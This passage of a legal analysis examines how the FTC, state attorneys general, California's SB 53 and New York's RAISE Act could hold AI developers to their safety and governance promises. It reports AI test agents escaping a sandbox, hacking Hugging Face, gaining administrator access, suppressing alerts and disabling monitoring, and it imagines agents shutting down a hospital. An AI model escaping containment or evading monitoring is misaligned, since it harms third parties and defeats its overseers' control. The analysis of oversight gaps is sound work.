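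Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which in October told AI companies to report incidents immediately. He agrees with other officials that companies should not release unsafe systems, but he has also accused AI firms of frightening Americans to win rules that keep out smaller rivals (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Given that view, the FTC under Ferguson might investigate whether companies overstated the dangers of AI as well as their precautions.

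### If a company quietly removes a commitment

Suppose an AI company's safety policy has promised since 2025 that an outside laboratory will test how useful each new model is to hackers. In March the company deletes the promise without telling anyone, and in April it releases a model that no outsider has tested. The model works well, and no customer can show a loss.

If consumers suffered no loss, an unfairness case would probably fail, but a deception case could still succeed. Under the FTC's 1983 deception test, consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently had they known the truth, even if the product worked perfectly.

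The FTC would have more trouble finding a false statement, because the company stopped making the promise before it broke it. If a sales brochure or an answer to a business customer's security questionnaire still repeated the promise in April, the agency would have a fairly simple case.

Without such a document, the FTC would have to argue that the company's silence misled existing customers. It made a similar argument in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons and rewrote its privacy policy so that it could rent out data customers had already provided. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms could be unfair or deceptive. The argument would be weaker for most chatbot subscribers, who can cancel within a month, than it was for Gateway's customers, who could not take their data back. It would work best for customers who had paid for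 a year in advance or built their own software around the company's models.

The company would reply that its policy allowed revisions and that hardly any subscribers had read it. A vague disclaimer might not protect the company, since the FTC doesn't always accept fine print as a correction. An internal email predicting that nobody would notice the deletion could help either side, because it suggests both that the company hid the change and that the promise mattered little to customers.

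If the FTC won, it could order the company not to misrepresent its safety testing, and perhaps to give customers 30 days' notice before weakening a commitment. It would probably recover no money, because no customer lost any. The company would not have to restore the outside tests, and the directors who dropped them would keep their seats. The notice requirement might be the most useful part of the order, since it would give business customers and the company's overseers time to object before the company released another untested model.

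## State consumer, nuisance and AI safety laws

The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception, but many states can. Besides supervising charities, state attorneys general enforce laws that apply to any business, whatever its legal form or mission. These laws do not require directors to follow a mission, but they can affect governance indirectly. A company's safety decisions may violate them, and a judge may then order the company to change those decisions.

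### California's unfair competition law

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, known as the Unfair Competition Law, bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state needs to prove only one of the three:

- An unlawful practice breaks some other law. The Unfair Competition Law borrows almost any statute and adds its own penalties.
- A fraudulent practice is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.
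- An unfair practice is harder to define. Some California courts weigh the harm against the practice's usefulness, while others ask whether it offends a policy found in a statute.

A judge can order the company to stop the practice and return money it took from customers. Since 2024, the attorney general has also been able to seek the company's profits from the practice. Public prosecutors, but not private plaintiffs, can seek a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

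The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a total the trial judge reached by counting each misleading communication. If a judge counted 80 unsafe tests by an AI company, the company would owe at most $200,000. If the judge instead counted each of a million Californians who had read a false safety claim, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state therefore has a financial reason to build a case around what a company said.

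Private people can sue under the same law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two SpaceX companies, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems, and it quotes their chief executives on the danger. The nonprofits may have standing because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna over staff time it had spent countering one of Aetna's policies. The defendants include a charity, two public benefit corporations and several ordinary companies, and the claim against each is the same because the law applies equally to all of them.

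### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition, such as a polluted river, that endangers the health of a considerable number of people at once or interferes with their enjoyment of life or property. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant created the condition or helped create it. The main remedy is abatement, an order to remove the condition or pay for its removal.

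Nuisance law once dealt mostly with land, but states have extended it to harmful products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Other courts have resisted this extension, including Oklahoma's Supreme Court, which in 2021 threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson on the ground that nuisance law was not meant for regulating products.

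### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased, more capable model. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block high-risk hacking. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access, but they found a software flaw and got out.

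They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). About 700 agents took part, according to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

California sued the Foundation and the Group on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice makes these allegations in the complaint, and no court has yet ruled on them:

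- The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later.
- In the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.
- OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but it broke its own internal policies and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
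- Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access to some of them.
- OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The deception claim rests on the alleged gap between OpenAI's assurances and its practice. OpenAI could answer that it described its general approach and never promised that a sandbox would hold. That answer would be much weaker against the allegation about internal policies, because a judge can compare a written policy with a record of what staff did.

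The nuisance claim is more experimental. The attack hit one company, so the state has to argue that OpenAI's continuing tests endanger everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI can argue that it has already removed any danger. In August it announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. The state can reply that the safeguards still fall short. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

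California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. It says it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI may answer that seven weeks is a short time to produce records on dozens of incidents. California could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena without filing this lawsuit, but the lawsuit gives it broader rights to demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

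The state wants the court to order new testing practices and abatement of the nuisance, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The nonprofits' complaint partly supports him, because it also lists incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Other companies' failures are no defence to a deception claim, because each company made its own statements, but they could help OpenAI argue that its tests were reasonable by industry standards.

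### Why California did not lead with charity law

The complaint's opening allegations concern testing, public statements and subpoenas. None alleges that the Foundation's directors neglected their charitable purpose or relies on the California memorandum, and the complaint's caption cites no charity law.

The choice makes sense for a prosecutor. In a charity case, the state would have to prove that directors breached duties defined by Delaware law, and any damages would go to the Foundation. Under the consumer law, it can instead prove that a statement was likely to mislead, whatever the directors knew, and collect penalties for the public. The memorandum would have added little, because its firmest safety term lets the Foundation's safety committee halt a release, and the July agents were in an internal test that involved an unreleased model. A ruling based on consumer law would also apply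 to Anthropic and Google, which no charity controls.

Governance may still become an issue because the state named the Foundation as a defendant. California courts do not hold an organisation liable under the Unfair Competition Law merely because of a related organisation's misconduct. The state must show that the Foundation took part in the practice or controlled it. OpenAI has told regulators and the public that the Foundation controls the Group, which helps the state's case.

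The Foundation could reply that its safety committee knew nothing about the tests. That might get it out of this case, but it would give the attorney general evidence for a separate case about whether the committee was doing its job. The state has ten years to bring a charity case, so it can wait until it has seen the documents. If the Foundation loses this case, it might have to pay penalties out of money meant for its charitable purpose.

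### What the other states are pursuing

Many states besides California are acting against OpenAI, and most of them have focused on ChatGPT. The table separates the parts of each action that concern the product from those closer to governance.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Product | Closer to governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 42 attorneys general, by subpoena | Advertising, health data, effects on minors and older people, flattery by the chatbot | None reported |
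| June and 14 October | Florida, then eight other states, by separate lawsuits | False claims of safety, harm to children, use of children's data | OpenAI's nonprofit status and a broken promise on safety research, both as evidence in the October suits; Iowa's claim about testing agents |
| 3 August | 15 attorneys general, by letter | None reported | Failure to check that the test environment was sealed |
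| 16 November | California, by lawsuit | Misleading claims to customers about safeguards | Unsafe internal tests, breach of internal policies, resistance to subpoenas |

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the June subpoena for the coalition, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was cooperating. The subpoena would cover the same subjects if OpenAI had never had a charity.

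Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the October suits in their own courts, but the suits share lawyers and long passages of text. The main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety partly through its "largely abandoned" nonprofit status and partly through a broken pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

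The states use these facts about governance as evidence of misleading advertising. If Nebraska won, a judge could stop OpenAI from suggesting that its charity makes ChatGPT safe, but would have no reason to order the Foundation to exercise more control, because Nebraska did not sue over too little control. Iowa's separate count about testing autonomous agents comes closer to a governance claim, since it concerns a decision OpenAI made inside its laboratories.

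Iowa had also led the August letter, and its Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). All 15 signatories were Republicans (Whitford, 2026, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*), while Bonta is a Democrat, so a change of party in one office is unlikely to end the pressure. The larger practical risk is inconsistency, because nine state courts will hear similar claims about ChatGPT while Delaware and the FTC also investigate OpenAI. An order on testing from any one court would in effect apply nationwide, because OpenAI can't easily run its experiments under different rules for each state.

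### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the first state law to require AI developers to describe their internal safety governance and follow that description. Its strictest rules apply to developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

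These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including a model that evades oversight, and the "internal governance practices" that make sure staff carry the framework out. The law does not specify those practices. A company could satisfy the statute by giving the decision to either an independent committee or its chief executive, as long as the framework disclosed this.

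SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises binding, but only as the company wrote them, so a loosely drafted promise gives the company a good defence. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

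Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework, for example by removing a promise of outside testing, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and explain it. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company follows its framework.

The law also requires large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously and to pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This matters because Delaware law treats directors who never learned of a risk differently from directors who weighed it and went ahead. Developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing safety risks, and those staff can sue if it happens.

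Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt in July's Hugging Face attack. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the attack met none of these conditions, even though it is the best-known loss of control so far.

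Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation. It is unclear whether California has used this power. The November complaint does not cite SB 53 in its caption, although the state could treat a breach of it as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could also be far higher for a single false statement that reached millions of people.

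New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet been able to enforce it. The amended act resembles California's SB 53 and, like it, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have allowed $10 million and $30 million.

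### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote several times to congressional leaders to oppose the ban, according to his office, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding.

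An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress has to pass a statute, or a judge has to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Challengers would have difficulty arguing that California is regulating the whole country, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of them raised elsewhere. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) described the debate over federal preemption as unresolved in July 2026, with attorneys general emerging as the main enforcers. States have continued to file suits under their own laws since then.

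SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the most vulnerable to a federal override because they single out AI developers. Consumer and nuisance laws apply to every business, and a late compromise in 2025 would have spared such general laws unless they placed an undue burden on AI. Congress could therefore remove the rules on safety frameworks and reports to directors while still letting states punish deception after it happens. Charity supervision would probably remain under any version of the proposal.

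### If a test injures someone who never used the product

In a hypothetical case, a San Francisco developer tests an unreleased model over a weekend. The model's agents escape through a flaw that an engineer reported a month earlier, and they disable a Fresno hospital's computers for nine hours. The hospital turns ambulances away, so a man having a stroke, who has never used a chatbot, reaches another hospital too late to prevent permanent brain damage.

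He can sue for negligence without having bought anything. He would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the delay caused his injury. The engineer's report would be strong evidence of carelessness. Since January 2026, California law has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Causation would be harder to prove, because some stroke patients suffer the same damage even when they reach hospital quickly. The Unfair Competition Law would help him little, since he paid the developer nothing and private plaintiffs can't recover damages under it.

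The attorney general could bring a deception case if the developer had told the public that its tests were contained. The state would not have to prove that the man saw the statement or that he was injured. A nuisance claim would be stronger here than in the Hugging Face case, because the shutdown endangered everyone who relied on the hospital. But the agents would be gone by the time the state sued, so the state would have to show that the next test was also dangerous.

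SB 53 would require the developer to report within 15 days because it lost control of a model and somebody was hurt. The developer could owe up to $1 million if it hid the injury, and a similar sum if its framework promised to fix known flaws before testing and it had ignored the engineer. A developer with revenue below $500 million would not need a framework but would still have to report the injury.

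None of these claims would test whether the directors had honoured the company's mission. Suppose the engineer's warning had reached them in a quarterly report and they had let the test go ahead to keep pace with a rival. The man's damages would cover the same medical bills and lost earnings, though he might also win punitive damages for conscious disregard of the danger. In the state's case, a judge could change how the company is governed by ordering an outside inspection of the sandbox before every test, and perhaps by requiring the directors to sign off on the results.

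## Overlaps and gaps, tested on eight cases

Two attorneys general, the IRS and the OpenAI Foundation's own directors could all act if the Foundation violated its purpose. A mission-driven start-up with no charity behind it may have nobody watching. The table applies the five tests of authority to eight cases. Its last column records whether anyone has used the power, which is the best available evidence of whether they are able and willing to act.

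| Case | Which body | Who may start | Standard | Remedy | Ever used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A charity's directors never use their safety powers | Attorneys general of California and Delaware, through the courts | The attorney general; in California also a director, an officer or a relator | Whether directors were disloyal or failed to inform themselves | An order to review the danger; removal of directors | Not against an AI company |
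| 2. A company asks to loosen its agreement with an attorney general before listing | The attorney general who signed it | The company; outsiders have no say | None in the agreement, though charity law still binds the directors | A refusal, or a suit to protect charitable assets | No known request |
| 3. Founders and employees outvote a mission trust | Court of Chancery | The trustees; stockholders who meet the trust agreement's conditions | Whether the vote followed the charter and the trust agreement | An order cancelling an invalid vote | No |
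| 4. A company quietly weakens its published safety policy | FTC; state attorneys general | The agencies; under some state laws, customers who lost money | Whether a statement misled people; under California's SB 53, whether a large developer published the change | A ban on false claims; state penalties | By the FTC, against other kinds of company |
| 5. An internal test harms a stranger | Ordinary courts; state attorneys general | The injured party; the state | Reasonable care, deception or public nuisance | Damages; changes to testing | California sued OpenAI in November 2026; no ruling yet |
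| 6. Insiders buy a charity's shares cheaply | IRS; state attorneys general | The agency; in California also a director, an officer or a relator | Whether the charity received fair value | Tax on the insiders; return of the gain | Yes, at other charities |
| 7. A PBC votes to drop its public benefit | Court of Chancery | Stockholders | Whether the vote was valid | An order cancelling an invalid vote | xAI gave up a similar status in Nevada; no known challenge |
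| 8. An unlisted PBC with no charity behind it and no published promises drifts from its purpose | Court of Chancery | Holders of at least 2 percent of the shares | Whether directors were informed, free of conflicts and not irrational | An order to weigh the public benefit; rarely damages | No |

Enforcement can fail for lack of jurisdiction, a plaintiff, a usable standard, a fitting remedy, or the capacity or will to act, and most of the eight cases have more than one of these gaps. The law is strongest on underpriced share sales, because an investigator can compare the price with a valuation. It is much weaker when the complaint is that directors misjudged a danger.

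### No jurisdiction, or no plaintiff

Suppose a well-known researcher founds an AI company whose charter names safe development as its public benefit. The company publishes no safety policy and sells to a few businesses. Three years later it has closed its safety team to keep up with its rivals.

The IRS and the states' charity lawyers have no jurisdiction over the company's mission, because no charity is involved. The FTC has jurisdiction over the company but no misleading claim to pursue, and the SEC could act only if the company had deceived its investors. The only remaining route is a suit in the Court of Chancery. If the company is worth $10 billion, a plaintiff needs $200 million of its stock, and investors that large have probably approved the change of direction. Outsiders may never hear of the change, since the company has to report on its public benefit only to stockholders, every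 two years.

This form may become common. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to found AI companies, did not give anyone the power to override investors for the sake of a mission (reported in Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

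Some people would not call this a gap, because no donor gave the company money, no customer relied on a false claim, and it never had a tax exemption. The people most likely to have relied on its mission are employees who took the job because of it, and few of them own enough stock to sue. The problem also shrinks if the company grows large enough for SB 53's strictest rules, because it must then publish a safety framework, and California can penalise it for violating it.

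Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has possible plaintiffs, but public agencies probably have no jurisdiction over it because it is neither a charity nor a business. If the founders and employees voted together to override the trust, the trustees could sue in the Court of Chancery, but the judge would mainly ask whether the vote had followed the charter and the trust agreement.

The trustees might also rely on *In re Sears Hometown* (2024), in which the Court of Chancery held that a controlling stockholder may not use its votes to harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. But the judge accepted the controller's removal of two directors to block a plan to liquidate much of the retail chain, because the controller honestly believed the plan would destroy value. Anthropic's founders would presumably make a similar argument if they overrode the trust to release a profitable model.

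Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that the power to end the trust makes Anthropic's arrangement workable, because trustees who could lose their positions will not go too far. A supermajority of investors held that power then. Since the listing, the founders and employees have held it, so the same pressure now discourages trustees from upsetting the managers they are supposed to check.

### No usable standard

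OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes his testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had held up others. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

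Less is known about what the committee did before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. Agents in supposedly separate test environments had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later, and the attack followed. Nobody outside OpenAI and its regulators knows whether the committee heard about any of this.

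The committee probably had the authority to step in. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives it oversight of safety in "model development and deployment", so its role is wider than approving releases. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval, but the attorney general is entitled to a copy and could compare what the committee was supposed to see with what it saw.

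The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the Group. They could not easily blame the company for a lack of help, because clause 13 of the memorandum lets the Foundation call on the Group's staff for free.

An attorney general could therefore argue that the directors had never set up a way to learn of serious dangers. The case would be much weaker if the committee had received a full report in June and accepted the staff's advice, because no statute or agreement specifies how dangerous a test must be before a committee has to stop it.

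### No fitting remedy

OpenAI has two public safety documents, and the differences between them show how a company can weaken a promise without deleting it. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with its newer Frontier Governance Framework. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and to have outsiders help test its models and safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the Frontier Governance Framework mostly concerns models it releases.

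SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it adopted under that law, so OpenAI faces the clearest penalty for breaking its newer, weaker document. If OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework, California would probably have to show that the company had misled the public about it. But if the newer document largely leaves out internal use, as Not For Private Gain suggests, the document itself might violate SB 53.

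OpenAI also promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and in September 2026 the document was 17 months old. By then OpenAI had classified its Astra model as having critical hacking ability, but the framework had no safeguards for models at that level. The company had said in August that it would update the document and had slowed some training in the meantime, so the promises had some effect.

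A missed yearly review would be easy to prove, but a deception case over it would achieve little. The FTC could order OpenAI to stop claiming that it reviews the framework every year, and the company could comply by deleting the claim. An outsider who sued over an internal test could win damages, but the same directors would oversee the next test.

### No capacity or no will

The IRS has a precise rule against selling a charity's shares cheaply to insiders, but it lacks enough staff to value the shares and trace who gained. Enforcing looser agreements with an attorney general depends on that office's willingness, because it can waive the promises it negotiated.

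Fried thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms if its structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price. No such request had become public by early December 2026. If California agreed, the change would need no hearing, court approval or consultation with outsiders.

Delaware would be a partial check. Its attorney general separately secured the safety committee's powers and the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, so OpenAI would have to persuade both states to drop those terms. But California could release OpenAI from the terms missing from Delaware's list, such as the yearly public report, without Delaware's agreement.

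An attorney general who wanted to resist would have more time than the 21-day notice period suggests, because under the memorandum an incomplete notice does not count as filed and the office can ask for more information. But an attorney general who agreed with the company could consent on the first day.

OpenAI's listing would restore some of the bargaining power that the states lost when the restructuring closed, because underwriters will want any dispute over control settled before they sell shares. It could also encourage a trade in California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The company might offer a large payment and safer testing in return for looser governance terms, or the state could demand stricter governance as a condition of settling. The memorandum does not require the attorney general to explain either bargain to the public.

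Politics may affect the outcome. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, reported that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general.

The current attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain. But outsiders cannot force an unwilling office to join a case. Musk named Bonta as a defendant in his federal lawsuit, and Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it under the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from most suits in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)).

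### One attack, three authorities

The Hugging Face attack shows how authorities can overlap. California, Delaware and the FTC are all looking into OpenAI's conduct, each on a different legal basis.

| | California | Delaware | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Not public; it could be public safety, consumer or charity law | Unfair or deceptive practices |
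| Stage by early December 2026 | Lawsuit | Subpoena | Demands for documents and testimony |
| Reach over the Foundation | Yes, if it took part in or controlled the practices | Yes, under charity law | Probably none, except as a witness |
| Other AI companies | Not in this lawsuit | None reported | Anthropic and others |
| Main remedy | Changes to testing, penalties and surrender of profits | Depends on the legal ground; under charity law, possibly removal of directors | An order that usually lasts 20 years, rarely with money for a first violation |

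The authorities need different evidence because their grounds differ. California and the FTC would both compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct, though the FTC would look more closely at what OpenAI told customers. A Delaware charity case would address governance most directly, because it would depend on what the Foundation's directors learned and when.

Other states have used consumer law to investigate or sue the Foundation. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's consumer law on 24 August, weeks after Alabama joined a coalition letter to OpenAI, and defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and its board members. The Florida Attorney General named both the Foundation and the Group in a consumer lawsuit. Neither state supervises the Foundation as a charity the way Delaware does, and the Foundation could argue that it does too little business in those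 states for their courts to have jurisdiction over it.

### What a second authority adds

When one authority accepts a company's account, another may ask for more. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control over its agents but admitted more than 80 to California. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of incident, and no court has examined them, but they suggest that investigators can learn much that voluntary reports leave out.

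A private lawsuit can also produce evidence for public authorities, even if the plaintiff loses. Musk's trial put Kolter's testimony on the record and revealed details of OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders had invested. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, cited evidence from the trial when it asked Bonta to reopen the agreement in *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026). Ten state attorneys general have also asked the SEC to examine Sam Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

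Authorities can share some of what they find. The FTC may give investigative files to state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential. The IRS is much more restricted, although it can tell state charity officials when it proposes to revoke an exemption. The Delaware Department of Justice says prompting from both Delaware and California led OpenAI to drop its first restructuring plan. A company that had to satisfy only one state might have given up less.

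### What overlap costs

OpenAI has now received demands about the same attack from California, Delaware, Alabama and the FTC. Members of a Senate subcommittee also sent Altman letters, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Each demand may define an incident differently and cover different dates. Lawyers and engineers have to answer all of them, which may take some engineers away from fixing the test environments. This burden is real, but OpenAI has weaker grounds to complain about it if, as California says, the company withheld most of what the state had asked for.

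Overlapping investigations can also spread mistakes. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the state accuses OpenAI of having "released" the experimental model, but the agents escaped from an internal test. A legal rule on releasing models may not apply to a model the company never meant to release.

Orders from different authorities could conflict. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the attack, including an agent's notes to itself about escaping its controls. The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete improperly obtained data and the models they trained on it, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. If it ordered a similar deletion here, OpenAI could not obey both until the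 authorities agreed on what it should keep. More often, a company can satisfy two orders by following the stricter one.

A charity case would probably lead to a dispute over which court should hear it. Jennings might ask the Court of Chancery to remove a Foundation director while Bonta asked a San Francisco judge to order the same director to stay and carry out a safety review. OpenAI (2025) can still contest California's authority and has agreed to San Francisco's courts only for disputes under the memorandum.

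The last problem is selective enforcement, which is OpenAI's objection to California's lawsuit. Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers the OpenAI incident arguably the most serious. To get a case dismissed as selective, a company usually has to prove that prosecutors chose it for a forbidden reason, such as punishing its speech. The overlap helps a little here, because the FTC is investigating several companies at once.

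### Whether anyone should close the gaps

Fried and Reiter doubt that stronger guardians would help a mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales through the brand's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the board wanted.

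They see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023, which ended with Altman back in charge and the directors most worried about safety gone. Courts and agencies might cause more defeats of this kind if they pushed guardians to be bolder.

But Fried and Reiter have only three companies to draw on, and Anthropic's guardians have not yet faced a serious test. In the other two, the guardians lost because the company or its employees could overpower them, which could just as well be a reason to give guardians more legal support. Their argument is also a weak defence of directors who never look at the evidence, since that does not serve any company's mission.

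People who accept that the gaps matter disagree about whether to create a new regulator, let more people sue, or make better use of existing powers.

### A new regulator

A regulator could open a case without waiting for an injured customer or a large stockholder. It could also employ people who understand AI and follow one company for years. Britain has had such an official since 2005 for community interest companies, a form of business with a public purpose. The official can investigate these companies and replace their directors, and the companies cannot simply turn into ordinary businesses. Delaware could give an official similar powers over PBCs, which would fill the gap in the start-up case and make it much harder to drop a public benefit by a vote.

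The strongest objection to having Delaware inspect public benefit corporations (PBCs) and make it hard to leave is that companies choose to be PBCs. Founders who were serious about a mission would take on extra duties, while their rivals could stay ordinary corporations. xAI gave up its benefit status when the rules were still light. The regulator would also need a clearer rule than "balance these interests", or it would struggle, as judges do, to decide when directors have breached their duties.

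A regulator that covered all leading AI developers would avoid the first problem. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. New York's new AI office will have narrower powers from January 2027. Neither the federal programme nor the New York office would check whether directors had honoured their company's mission, but if the law required all developers to make safe models, the public would have less need to rely on a company's own promises.

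OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* urged California not to duplicate federal safety work or create inconsistent rules. After the Hugging Face attack, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The changes it wants include independent audits and shutdown controls, the *OpenAI Report Card* notes. Independent audits would help in many of the eight cases because directors, stockholders and prosecutors would learn of dangers they might otherwise miss.

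### More plaintiffs

Letting more people sue would cost the state little and would not depend on any official's courage. The strongest proposal would give the right to sue to people who already have a duty to the mission. Delaware could let a body like the LTBT enforce the balancing duty without owning 2 percent of the stock, or let a Foundation director who loses a vote on safety bring the case. The model law that many other states used as the basis for their benefit corporation statutes already allows a company's articles or bylaws to name additional people who can sue over its public benefit.

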